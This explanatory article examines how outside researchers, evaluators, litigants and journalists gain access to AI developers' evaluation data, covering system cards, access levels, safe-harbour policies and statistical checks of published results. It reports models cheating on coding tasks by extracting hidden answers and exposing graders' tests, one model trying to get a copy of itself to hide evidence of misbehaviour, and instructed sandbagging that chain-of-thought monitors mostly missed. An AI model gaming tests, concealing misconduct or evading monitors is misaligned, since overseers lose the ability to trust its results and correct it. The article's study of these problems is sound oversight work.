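# Access of outside researchers and civil society to evaluation data held by AI developers

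## Evaluation data, the outsiders who seek it, and the kinds of access

Companies that build large AI models test them before release and usually keep testing them afterwards. In a typical test, or evaluation, researchers give the model questions or scenarios and analyse its responses, as NPR explained in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. Some evaluations measure what a model can do in areas such as hacking or biology. Others check for bad behaviour, such as lying or taking actions nobody asked for, and a few examine the company's safety procedures. The results help a developer decide whether to add safeguards, postpone a release or go ahead. Developers publish some results and keep most of the others private. Academic researchers, non-profit evaluators, advocacy groups, journalists and people suing the companies have all sought the unpublished results.

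### What a developer holds after a test

Evaluation data is everything a test produces, and the score is the smallest part of it. The data also includes transcripts, which are full records of what a model read, wrote and did during each run. A transcript may include the chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer and that developers often hide from ordinary users. Sayash Kapoor, who studies the evaluation of AI agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves), gave an example to the Associated Press for *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). If an agent books a flight, a tester who checks only the booking marks the task as solved, but the agent may have made a huge mistake along the way that only the full list of its steps would show.

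The developer also holds the scoring rule, which defines success, and the elicitation settings, which are the instructions, tools, surrounding software and number of attempts the testers used to draw out the model's best performance. These settings matter because a low score may mean that the model lacks the ability or that the testers did not try hard enough to elicit it. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) argues that full reports and transcripts could help distinguish the two. It also notes that some developers report only results obtained with safeguards switched on, which makes a system look less dangerous than it would be if a user bypassed them.

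Test results also depend on which version of the model the testers used. Developers save copies, known as checkpoints, at several points in training, and a model can change a good deal in its last weeks before release. A result for an early checkpoint may be weak evidence of how the public version behaves.

A second body of records concerns the company's conduct. Most large developers have published a safety framework, a policy that lists the dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do when one appears. OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework, which includes a "Critical" threshold for a model's ability to improve AI systems. Someone at the company has to judge whether a new model has reached that threshold. The record of that decision, including its date and the evidence behind it, is policy-implementation evidence, as are incident files and logs from systems that monitor the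 model in use. A developer could run every test properly and still skip a step that its framework promises, and the test transcripts would not show it. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US government agency, made a similar point in *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024), which said that a rigorous inquiry could need access to "governance controls and design decisions" as well as to the model.

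### Kinds of access

The most limited form of access is the published summary, usually a system card, which is the report a developer issues with a new model. Anyone can read it for free and without permission, but the developer chooses what it contains. Evaluators told NPR that no standard governs what such reports include, and the reports can give little detail about how the developer reached its results.

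Black-box access means sending inputs to a model and reading its outputs. Any customer has a form of it once a product is on sale. Invited evaluators may also get the model before release, its raw chain of thought, a version without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests, or a version with its safety filters off. Charnock and colleagues class all of these as black-box because the evaluator still cannot look inside the model. Evaluators can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, so the results depend heavily on which ones they think of.

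White-box access lets an evaluator see and change the model's internal numbers: its weights, which are set during training, and its activations, which change with each input. The evaluator can trace how the model represents a request, or retrain it to see whether a hidden ability surfaces. Grey-box access falls between black-box and white-box access. An evaluator might see the probability that the model gives to each possible next word, or train the model further on data they choose. If a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in ten thousand tries, a tester who reads only outputs could easily miss it, but one who sees the probabilities may find it in far fewer runs.

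Developers have good reason to hesitate, because outsiders can work out parts of a model's design from those same probabilities, and a leaked account of how to defeat a safety filter would help attackers. Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage most of this risk, for example by letting evaluators work through an interface while the weights stay on the company's servers.

Access to documents, logs and staff is a separate matter from depth of access to the model. An evaluator could inspect every weight and still have no idea why the company decided to release. For internal test results, Charnock and colleagues describe three degrees of disclosure:

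- At the minimal level the developer makes bare assertions, such as yes-or-no attestations (formal statements that confirm a fact). METR, a non-profit evaluator, once received one from OpenAI that its findings did not contradict the company's internal results.
- A substantial disclosure adds the method, the sample sizes and the statistical uncertainty.
- A comprehensive one hands over the full internal reports with their thresholds, the transcripts of attempts to break the model, and the analysis of how well the safeguards worked.

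An attestation puts the company's claims on record, but the evaluator still cannot check them. At the most extensive level of access, some evaluators work in the developer's offices for a period and can question staff directly.

Charnock and colleagues combine model access and information into three levels. Black-box access with minimal information might be enough for a minor update. They suggest grey-box access with substantial information for a large jump in capability, and white-box access with comprehensive information when a release decision depends on the result. The proposal is a sensible way to describe the access and information an evaluator received, but it does not oblige any developer to provide them.

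Short deadlines limit all of these kinds of access. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. NPR found that SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' biological capabilities, had agreed to five business days with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and narrowed its work to fit, but received only four. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another evaluator, said that outside testers often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, attributed this to the companies having "all the bargaining power", which seems right as long as evaluators need an invitation.

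### Who the outsiders are

Academics want results that others can reproduce, so they need the same model version to stay available, along with the original test settings and the freedom to publish. How much access they need depends on the question. According to NTIA, access to inputs and outputs may be enough to find out whether a system discriminates unlawfully, while estimating the damage a malicious user could do may require much more access. NTIA also listed the risk that a company may claim researchers broke its terms of service or infringed its copyright.

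Non-profit evaluators such as METR and SecureBio mostly want to test models for dangerous capabilities before release, with safeguards turned off. Only the developer can grant this access, and relying on it makes the evaluators less independent. METR has disclosed that its work with unreleased models and its free use of computing power on the companies' products give it an incentive to maintain "a cordial relationship with AI companies". It takes no other payment from them.

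Advocacy groups tend to care less about the measurements than about the decisions that companies and governments base on them. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, told the Associated Press that such decisions "should be explained and rationalized in the public eye". Workers, unions and artists have narrower questions, such as whether a developer trained its model on their work. Most of these groups would get little use from a confidential briefing, because they need something they can cite.

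Journalists rely on sources and on leaked or published documents. The same Associated Press article draws partly on accounts from two former officials who spoke anonymously to protect colleagues still in their jobs. Such reporting can reveal information that no company or agency would volunteer, but readers have to take a good deal on trust.

Litigants need the most specific information, such as what the company's tests had shown about one product by a certain date, who knew, and what those people did about it. A court can order the company to give such records to the other side. It can also seal them, in which case the lawyers may be able to read them but researchers cannot.

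Governments have their own testing institutes, chiefly the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). They examine models under voluntary agreements, and the public sees what the institute and the developer agree to release. CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, and renegotiated its earlier ones with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Axios's *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, and developers often supplied copies with safeguards reduced or removed. The US government has since renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In November the Associated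 Press reported that it had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. According to the UK government, AISI passes its findings to developers so that they can strengthen their safeguards. AISI's access has been unreliable. Anthropic did not give it Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, and Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from the British until US agencies had tested them, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. By October AISI was testing the latest models again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, nevertheless conceded that a country using someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", as quoted in The Indian Express's *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

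### One model, three scores

An evaluation that METR (2026) published in June shows how little one can learn from a score without the records behind it. METR wanted to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that the model completes in half of its attempts. METR gave the model over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, as Transformer described in *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. It then estimated the time horizon from the pattern of the model's successes and failures.

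Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic agent software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using strategies that the task forbids, to get a better result. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others, its intermediate submissions included code that exposed the hidden tests METR would use to mark the work. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR chose to count these runs.

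| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | about 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not stated |

All three rows are estimates for the same model, yet the highest is more than 20 times the lowest. The middle estimate is so uncertain because discarding the attempts that involved cheating left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. METR considers none of the three a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

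A reader given only one of METR's two figures could not have guessed the other. Transformer notes that 11.3 hours puts Sol roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, whereas 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks. Black-box access would not have helped much, because an outsider could run new tests on Sol but could not see how METR had scored the old ones. To discover the problem, an outsider would need the transcripts, which show the model cheating, and the scoring rule, which determines whether those runs pass or fail. METR had both and chose to explain the difficulty. Readers of its post therefore know that the rule matters, but they would need the transcripts to judge whether METR correctly distinguished clever solutions from cheating.

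### Testing a remedy

Outsiders who find a failure often want to propose a fix. An intervention hypothesis is a testable claim that a particular change in training, safeguards or policy will reduce a measured failure. For example, METR suspects that the wording of task instructions affects how often a model cheats. A researcher could then hypothesize that an explicit ban on looking for hidden test files will halve the share of runs in which Sol cheats. To test this, the researcher would run the same checkpoint on the same tasks with and without the ban, and apply the same definition of cheating to both sets of transcripts.

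Even a clear drop in cheating on that test could mean either that the model is cheating less or that it is hiding its cheating better. This is a practical concern because the incidents OpenAI reported to METR included attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. The chain of thought or the developer's monitoring logs could help distinguish the two explanations. An outsider with access to neither can propose the remedy but is poorly placed to contest a company's claim that it worked.

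Access arrangements vary widely, but they can be compared by what the outsiders received, who decided that, what they could publish, and whether they could propose a remedy or contest the developer's claim that one works. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI decided what METR would receive. It supplied the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version (the name suggests fewer safeguards), the raw chain of thought, answers to a questionnaire and information about internal incidents. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post. Both sides informally understood that this review was for confidentiality, and METR reports that it changed no conclusions because of the review. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR warned readers not to treat the exercise as robust formal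 oversight.

METR had less information about remedies. It praised OpenAI for monitoring its internal use of the model and for not training against the chain of thought, since such training could teach a model to conceal its intentions. But METR considers it "impossible to validate" in a traditional pre-release test whether later models behave better or are only better at evading the monitors, because finding out requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

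## System cards and what can be checked from them

METR could explain why GPT-5.6 Sol had three different scores because it had the transcripts and the scoring rule. Most outsiders have neither and must work from the system card. Although the developer chooses what goes into a card, anyone can quote it, criticise it or recalculate its figures.

System cards vary a good deal, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes their adoption as uneven. In *GPT 5.5*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who had just read Anthropic's very long cards for two of its models, found OpenAI's "stingy" by comparison. Even a long card can leave a reader unable to retrace the steps from a test to a decision.

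### A biology test in the GPT-6 Astra card

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a test of tacit knowledge in biology, the practical know-how that people pick up in a laboratory and rarely write down. OpenAI thinks a lack of this knowledge is one of the main obstacles for a novice trying to create a known biological threat. Under its Preparedness Framework, a model that could give such a novice meaningful help counts as "High" capability and needs stronger safeguards.

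OpenAI built the test with Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy. The 60 multiple-choice questions have four options each and cover all five stages of creating a biological threat. The threshold is 80%, a baseline OpenAI derived from the most common expert answer to each question. Astra scored 63.33%, but it refused many questions or answered them only in part, because OpenAI trains its models to be careful with this material. If all of those responses count as correct, the score is 90%, above the threshold. OpenAI relies on the higher figure as a conservative upper bound on what the model knows.

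If OpenAI asked each question once, the two percentages imply 38 correct answers, 16 refusals or partial answers, and 6 wrong ones. Leaving out the 16 refusals or partial answers gives 38 out of 44, or 86%. SecureBio, whose own tests of Astra also appear in the card, excludes refusals in this way. The same set of answers therefore yields 63%, 86% or 90%, depending on the scoring rule. The 95% confidence interval around the 86% figure runs from about 73% to 94%, so under that rule the test does not show whether Astra is above the expert baseline.

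OpenAI does not state in the card's text how many times it ran the tacit-knowledge test. Another of its biology tests, ProtocolQA, has 108 questions, and Astra's score of 41.36% equals 44.67 correct answers. A single run could not produce that number unless the graders gave partial credit, so OpenAI presumably averaged several runs of ProtocolQA and may have done the same for the tacit-knowledge test. The text also contains no prompts, sample question or transcript for the tacit-knowledge test. On elicitation, OpenAI says only that it tried various methods "where relevant" and that the results are a lower bound on capability.

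OpenAI could have avoided refusals by testing a "helpful-only" version of Astra, which is not trained to refuse. OpenAI had such versions and used them in other biology tests, but the text reports no helpful-only score for this one.

The decision to treat Astra as High rests on four tests taken together.

| Test | Questions | Experts behind the baseline | Threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
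|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 | 36 | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | 108 | 19 | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% |
| Tacit knowledge | 60 | not stated | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 156 | 12 | 36.4% | 48.44% | 63.46% |

OpenAI concluded that three of the four results were above their thresholds and that, as a precaution, it should treat Astra as High. It gave no rule for how many results must be above their thresholds for a model to be treated as High. Only two would be above without the adjustment for refusals. OpenAI also suspects that the last two tests in the table are saturated, meaning that models now score too well for the tests to distinguish between them. The virology test is therefore the only one above its threshold without a caveat.

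OpenAI chose the more cautious classification, so these gaps do not make its decision look reckless. They matter more when a developer concludes that a model is *below* a threshold. Based on four other tests, OpenAI found that Astra did not reach the higher "Critical" level in biology. It set the thresholds for three of them partly by surveying 14 outside experts, and wrote each time that choosing a threshold was difficult. A model might also score low on purpose. When OpenAI instructed Astra to do this and to avoid detection, a monitor reading its chain of thought caught under 11% of the sabotaged answers on one set of questions. OpenAI did not find Astra hiding underperformance when the model was only told about the monitor, but concluded that it probably could not reliably catch a model that tried.

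The transcripts would help with some of these doubts. In a protein-binding test that OpenAI is now retiring, the model had to pick the working designs from a set of five without being told how many worked. OpenAI discovered by reading transcripts that some interim checkpoints had inferred the number from a variable whose name included "single_true", which the scores alone could not have shown.

### A standard for reporting such tests

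McCaslin and colleagues proposed a reporting standard called STREAM in 2025, starting with chemical and biological tests. It asks for most of what is missing above, under six headings. The tacit-knowledge test does reasonably well on some of them:

- Threat relevance covers the danger the test bears on, the score that would cause concern, and an example question. OpenAI supplies the first two.
- Test construction and scoring covers the number and format of the questions, and how the developer checked the answers. OpenAI gives the number and format but says little about how anyone checked the answer key.
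- Elicitation covers the exact model version, the safeguards switched on during the test, and the effort made to draw out the model's best performance. For this test, OpenAI provides only its general statement.
- Model performance covers the scores, the number of runs and the statistical uncertainty. The text gives two scores to two decimal places, without the number of runs.
- Baseline performance covers who the human experts were and how they took the test. OpenAI gives their consensus score and nothing about the experts.
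- Interpretation covers the conclusion and what evidence would have changed it. OpenAI notes that further laboratory studies "may ultimately change this conclusion", but does not say what result would do so.

Most of these items would take a sentence or two to report. OpenAI can provide such details, as it does elsewhere in the same card for a test of deliberate underperformance. It reports that the test used 400 questions with three samples each, and gives 95% confidence intervals and the method for calculating them.

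### What a reader can do with counts

The number of runs matters because AI models do not behave the same way every time. The UK AI Security Institute reported that one model finished its network test in 3 of 10 runs and that a later version finished it in 6 of 10. With so few runs, chance could explain some or all of the difference.

With so few runs, though, the true success rates are very uncertain. The Wilson method, a standard one that OpenAI also uses, gives a 95% confidence interval of 11% to 60% for the first version and 31% to 83% for the second. These intervals overlap a lot, but overlap is a crude test of whether the rates differ, so it is better to calculate how often chance would produce a gap this large.

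Suppose the two versions were equally capable and the nine successes fell at random among the twenty runs. Of the 167,960 ways to place the successes, 62,120 give one version at least six and the other three or fewer. So a gap at least as big as the observed one would appear about 37% of the time without any real difference (Fisher's exact test). Researchers usually want that figure to be below 5% before they claim an effect. The later version may well be better, and other tests might show it, but these counts alone do not establish an improvement.

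If the institute had reported only "30%" and "60%", nobody outside it could have done this calculation. The same percentages from 100 runs each would be strong evidence, because chance alone would produce such a gap less than once in 10,000 tries.

OpenAI publishes counts for one of its own hacking tests, Sandbox Bench. Of the same 22 targets, Astra broke into 10 and GPT-5.6 Sol into 1. OpenAI does not say whether Astra also solved Sol's one target. If it did not, which is the less favourable case for Astra, then Astra alone solved 10 targets and Sol alone solved 1. If the models were equally good, a split that lopsided would occur only about 1.2% of the time. The counts therefore support the conclusion that Astra is better at this kind of task. However, the text does not state how many attempts each model had per target, and the result may not carry over to other software.

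### Checking claims about safeguards

Readers have more trouble checking whether a remedy works. OpenAI reports that new training made Astra much more robust to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into giving harmful help. In one test, the prompts came from attacker models that OpenAI had instructed to jailbreak earlier GPT models, so those earlier models were bound to do badly, as OpenAI acknowledges. To check that Astra had not only learned to resist the attacks it was trained on, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker it had not used to generate training data. It also ran attackers that adapt to the model's replies, and again found an improvement. These results are better evidence, but outsiders cannot run OpenAI's internal attackers to verify them.

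OpenAI also claims that Astra is better aligned than Sol, based partly on a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. But in the same card, OpenAI reports that Astra controls its chain of thought better than Sol does and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. If the flags came from a monitor that reads the chain of thought, as OpenAI's internal monitoring does, the reduction is open to the same doubt as a drop in Sol's cheating would be. Resolving that doubt would require the transcripts, including those the monitor did not flag.

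Published results can also be wrong. Nineteen days after publishing the card, on September 22, OpenAI revised Astra's scores on a set of health questions because the original test had been misconfigured. It recorded the change in a public log, which is good practice, but a reader of the original card would have needed the test settings to find the mistake.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

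Many developers besides OpenAI publish results that outsiders cannot reproduce. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities started in 2023, scores companies on what they disclose about their main AI model. The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators worth one point each: 34 on the resources that went into the model (such as data and computing power), 30 on the model itself, and 36 on its use and effects after release.

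Seven companies submitted reports on their own practices. For the other six, including Anthropic, the team compiled reports from public sources with the help of an AI agent. Two researchers then scored each indicator independently. They agreed in 89.4% of cases and settled the rest by discussion. Each company had a week to first respond, and the exchanges that followed raised scores by almost 10 points on average. The results therefore depend partly on how much effort a company puts into dealing with the Index, as Wan and colleagues recognise.

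The average score in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index was 40.69, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 37 in 2023. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Meta fell from 60 to 31, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*. The indicators also changed, so the drop in the average can't all be attributed to growing secrecy. Only nine of the 100 stayed the same, 55 were new, and the team deliberately made several stricter. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) notes that 30% of the companies the team contacted agreed to submit reports, down from 74% the year before. Some companies did stop disclosing information they had shared in 2024, such as AI21 Labs, which no longer published the computing power and energy it used for training.

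The indicators on evaluation and risk are more informative than the average here.

| What the company discloses | Companies out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Capability test results, at release | 12 |
| Code and prompts to reproduce the capability tests | 2 |
| Overlap between training data and capability tests | 0 |
| Risk test results, at release | 4 |
| Code and prompts to reproduce the risk tests | 1 |
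| Outside parties contracted to evaluate risk | 5 |
| Thresholds for unacceptable risk | 7 |
| Tests of how well its mitigations work | 3 |
| Code and prompts to reproduce the mitigation tests | 0 |

Nearly every company published capability results, but most did not publish risk results. Wan and colleagues plausibly suggest that this is because good capability scores help sell a model, while a published risk could expose the company to lawsuits. The last row matters most for anyone who wants to contest a remedy. Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI disclosed tests of their mitigations, but no company released what an outsider would need to repeat those tests.

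The Index is a limited guide to safety because it gives points for disclosure, which a company can earn by reporting a weak test. It also covers companies' main models as of May 2025 (o3 for OpenAI), and the cards for current models may do better or worse. The overall score also doesn't show some strengths. OpenAI and Anthropic each satisfied 60% of the risk indicators and 80% of the mitigation indicators, well above the averages of 32% and 37%.

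### The late model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro

Outsiders can sometimes use the public record to challenge a company's conduct, even when they cannot check its results. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in late March 2025 without a model card, its name for a system card, and published a short one about three weeks later. Anyone could compare these dates with the AI safety commitments that Google and other companies had made at a 2024 summit in Seoul, which included being open about how they test their models.

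Google at first said that its release of Gemini 2.5 was experimental and that a card would follow when the model became generally available. Critics were unconvinced because the public was already using the model. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, that accused Google DeepMind of breaking its commitments. Google replied that it was honouring them and that the model had gone through rigorous safety checks, including by the UK AI Security Institute and other outside testers.

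The critics had a strong case on timing, which required only dates and a public promise, but they had no comparable evidence about whether the tests were adequate. The Index that Wan and colleagues published that December assessed Google on Gemini 2.5. It did not include Google among the four companies it credited with publishing risk results at release, or among the five that disclosed which outside parties they had contracted to evaluate risk. California has since required some publication by law, which gives critics a firmer basis for complaint than a voluntary promise.

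Other critics have questioned the reasoning in a card. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that Anthropic sometimes offers more reassurance about that model than its evidence supports. For example, it criticizes the "very low" rating for alignment risk, which relied partly on AI judges very similar to the model being assessed. It does not claim that the model is unsafe, which would be hard to establish from a card.

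### Why developers withhold detail

Some secrecy is justified. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) accept that many details relevant to safety and security are legitimately confidential, and propose that independent auditors review them and publish conclusions. They also point out that public information rarely shows the exact conditions of a test, or whether the developer softened or left out negative findings. Developers' three main reasons for withholding detail all apply much more to methods than to results.

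The first reason for withholding data is the risk of misuse. A transcript in which a model successfully plans an attack could serve as instructions for a real one, so there is good reason to withhold such transcripts and some prompts. This risk rarely applies to a count of successes. For Sandbox Bench, OpenAI withheld the names of the affected software because all but one of the flaws were previously unknown and it was still reporting them to the software's maintainers. But it published how many targets of each type Astra had broken into. Scores for individual questions can be an exception, because they might show an attacker which steps a model is most useful for.

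Test contamination is the second reason. If a developer publishes its questions, later models may see them in training and score well from memory. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public set of hacking tasks based on known flaws, and OpenAI thinks contamination may have inflated the result. In one task, the model failed to exploit the intended flaw, recalled a different one by its catalogue number, and succeeded with that. OpenAI built a newer version from flaws disclosed after the model's knowledge cutoff. Developers therefore have a good reason to keep questions, answers and full transcripts private. But disclosing how many times they ran a test, or how many experts set the baseline, would not help a model pass it.

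A third reason to withhold evaluation data is to protect trade secrets. These may include the software a developer uses to get the best performance out of a model, and data that belongs to others. For example, several of OpenAI's biology tests use unpublished experimental results from companies and academics. Competitors would learn little from a confidence interval, but a company might reasonably want to hide the scores of a model it has not announced.

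Commercial embarrassment and legal liability could explain secrecy about results better than any of the three reasons, but companies are less likely to give them. Developers can publish unflattering results when they want to. OpenAI disclosed that the first layer of its production monitor caught only 2.1% of cases in which Astra, under instruction, deliberately failed coding tasks and tried to avoid detection. That figure is arguably more useful to an attacker than the number of times a multiple-choice test was run.

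## Testing models without the developer's permission

Outsiders who cannot get a developer's evaluation results can produce their own. Any customer can send prompts to a released model, record the replies and score them. If the developer has released the model's weights, researchers can download them and test the model on their own computers. They then have the prompts, the transcripts and the scoring rule, and can publish them without anyone's approval.

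When an artist tested the image generator Midjourney and reported a "visual plagiarism problem", Midjourney repeatedly suspended the artist's account without warning or explanation. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) describes this case and reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection also suspended accounts during public-interest research. The paper omits most of the details to protect the researchers, so it's hard to tell how common suspensions were.

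### Terms, lawsuits and moving targets

A developer can suspend a tester because its terms of service usually forbid the behaviour a safety test tries to produce. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) compares the terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI as of November 2025. All five prohibit abuse of their platforms, which often includes breaching a model's guardrails or getting around a ban. The paper concludes that the terms would prohibit independent research into how easily those guardrails fail. It also identifies narrower obstacles. For example, OpenAI does not allow national security uses without its review and approval, but the researchers could find no direct way to request a review.

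Davidson and colleagues read the terms but did not interview researchers, so their study shows what companies could punish but not whether they do. In 2024 Longpre and colleagues thought that OpenAI's enforcement was often lax. But researchers can't rely on leniency that the company might withdraw, and a suspension also stops any other work that depends on the account. Suspended researchers can lose hundreds of dollars in unrefunded fees, and some companies also block their credit cards and email addresses. Researchers told Longpre and colleagues that this uncertainty pushed them towards milder topics, such as text rather than images. These conversations were informal and only included people who had chosen to do safety research, so they missed anyone the risks had put off entirely.

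Two American laws add the threat of a lawsuit. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) lets a company sue someone who uses its computers without authorisation, and section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) lets it sue someone who bypasses technical protections on copyrighted works. It's unclear how either applies to prompting a chatbot, but in 2024, when OpenAI tried to have a copyright suit by the *New York Times* dismissed, it alleged that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking. Since 2022 the US Department of Justice has had a policy of not charging good-faith security researchers under the CFAA. That policy does not stop companies from suing, and it was written for research into security flaws rather than into problems such as a chatbot giving dangerous medical advice.

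Even testers who face no threats have practical problems. A developer can change or withdraw a model halfway through a study, so later researchers may be unable to repeat it. When a product refuses a request, an outsider often can't tell whether the model declined, a separate filter blocked the prompt, or the website cut off the answer, which makes it hard to propose a fix. Testers also pay for every run, and a reliable comparison may need many runs.

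### The safe-harbour campaign

Several large developers promised the White House in July 2023 that they would encourage outsiders to find and report flaws. In March 2024 more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for a firmer commitment, a safe harbour for independent AI evaluation. Longpre and colleagues split the idea into two commitments, one not to sue researchers and one not to suspend their accounts, because a developer could keep the first and still shut researchers out.

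Under a legal safe harbour, a developer would promise not to sue or threaten to sue good-faith researchers who followed its disclosure rules. It would treat their research as authorised under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, make no claim under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act and waive any conflicting terms of service. The most important condition, according to Longpre and colleagues, was that the company could not be the sole judge of good faith. Meta and Anthropic both reserved that judgement to themselves at the time. The promise would cover only civil suits by the company, so it could not protect a researcher from prosecution if a test produced material that is illegal to create or possess.

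A technical safe harbour would protect researchers' accounts. The developer would make all reasonable efforts not to penalise good-faith research, hear appeals against suspensions and reinstate anyone wrongly suspended. It would also run an access programme with independent review of proposals, and would not reject research because it went against the company's interests.

Campaigners also sought help from the government. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, pointed out that Congress had encouraged protections for security research but not yet for AI safety research. Others petitioned the US Copyright Office for an exemption to section 1201 covering research on generative AI. The Office reviews exemptions every three years, and in October 2024 it recommended against this one. It said most of the difficulties researchers described came from the companies'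 control of accounts and terms rather than from section 1201, and suggested that Congress or other agencies might be better placed to act. Although the petition failed, this reasoning supports the campaign's view that much of the problem lies in the companies' own rules.

A serious objection from developers is that they wrote these terms to deter misuse, and someone who wanted instructions for a weapon could claim to be doing research. Longpre and colleagues reply that protection would depend on people's conduct, which a court could examine afterwards, rather than on whether they called themselves researchers. Anyone who broke the law or ignored the disclosure rules would lose that protection.

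This is a good answer for lawsuits, because a company would give up only the right to sue people who had kept to its rules. It is less convincing for account suspensions, because a company may need to cut off a suspicious user within minutes, long before anyone can establish the user's motives. Longpre and colleagues suggest letting universities or non-profits approve researchers in advance, with access keys through which any misuse could be traced to the institution. That would probably work for academics, though an independent journalist might struggle to find a sponsor, and they acknowledge that companies could pick only a few partners or leave out their critics. Their alternative is to let researchers appeal after a suspension, which leaves them without access in the meantime.

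### What companies promise in 2026

Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) summarised a review of seven major developers, which found that none offered comprehensive protection for third-party research. In January 2026, HackerOne, which runs vulnerability-reporting programmes for other companies, published the nearest thing to an industry standard, its *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*. A company that adopts the statement promises to exempt good-faith AI research from conflicting terms "on a limited basis", to take no legal action, and to speak up for the researcher if someone else sues. The research must aim mainly to make the system or its users safer and must avoid harm. A researcher may lose this protection by demanding payment before revealing a flaw or by copying the system to build a competing product.

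Companies have to opt in to HackerOne's statement protecting good-faith research, and it covers only systems they own or control. HackerOne says in its guidance that a company should not decide alone whether research was in good faith, or withdraw protection retroactively. The statement itself includes neither point, which could matter in a dispute. It also contains no promise about account suspensions.

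Anthropic runs its bug bounty, which pays people who report flaws, through HackerOne. HackerOne's record of Anthropic's May 2026 bounty policy is blank where it would note adoption of the AI safe harbour, so it is unclear whether Anthropic has adopted it. Anthropic's own promise is much narrower. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* promises not to pursue legal action over good-faith security research, but excludes "red-teaming, adversarial testing of our models". Anthropic invites reports of jailbreaks by email, but on a plain reading, the policy does not promise researchers protection for the testing that produced those reports.

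| | Covers tests of model behaviour | Who judges good faith | Protects accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longpre and colleagues' proposal | Yes | Not the company alone | Yes |
| HackerOne's statement | Yes | Not stated; guidance says not the company alone | Not mentioned |
| Anthropic's policy | No | Anthropic | Not mentioned |

OpenAI moved further than Anthropic in 2024. After reading a draft of the proposal by Longpre and colleagues, it extended its safe harbour to "academic model safety research", although they still found the scope ambiguous. In March 2026 it opened a public bounty for safety and abuse problems, according to SecurityBrief UK's *OpenAI launches safety bug bounty for AI abuse risks* (2026). The bounty excludes jailbreaks, which OpenAI handles in private campaigns that researchers must apply to join. This exclusion concerns rewards, so it does not necessarily mean that OpenAI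 would punish someone for finding a jailbreak.

Payment for outside researchers has grown faster than their legal protection. In August 2024, no technology company had a formal process for paying independent researchers who found safety flaws in chatbot outputs, according to Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024). Anthropic has since offered up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak, one that works across many harmful requests, and OpenAI raised its equivalent reward in biology from $25,000 to $50,000. These programs are useful for finding holes in safeguards, but both companies choose who takes part, so researchers still need permission. Anthropic gives accepted participants its set of harmful biological questions but not the full internal rubric it uses to grade the answers.

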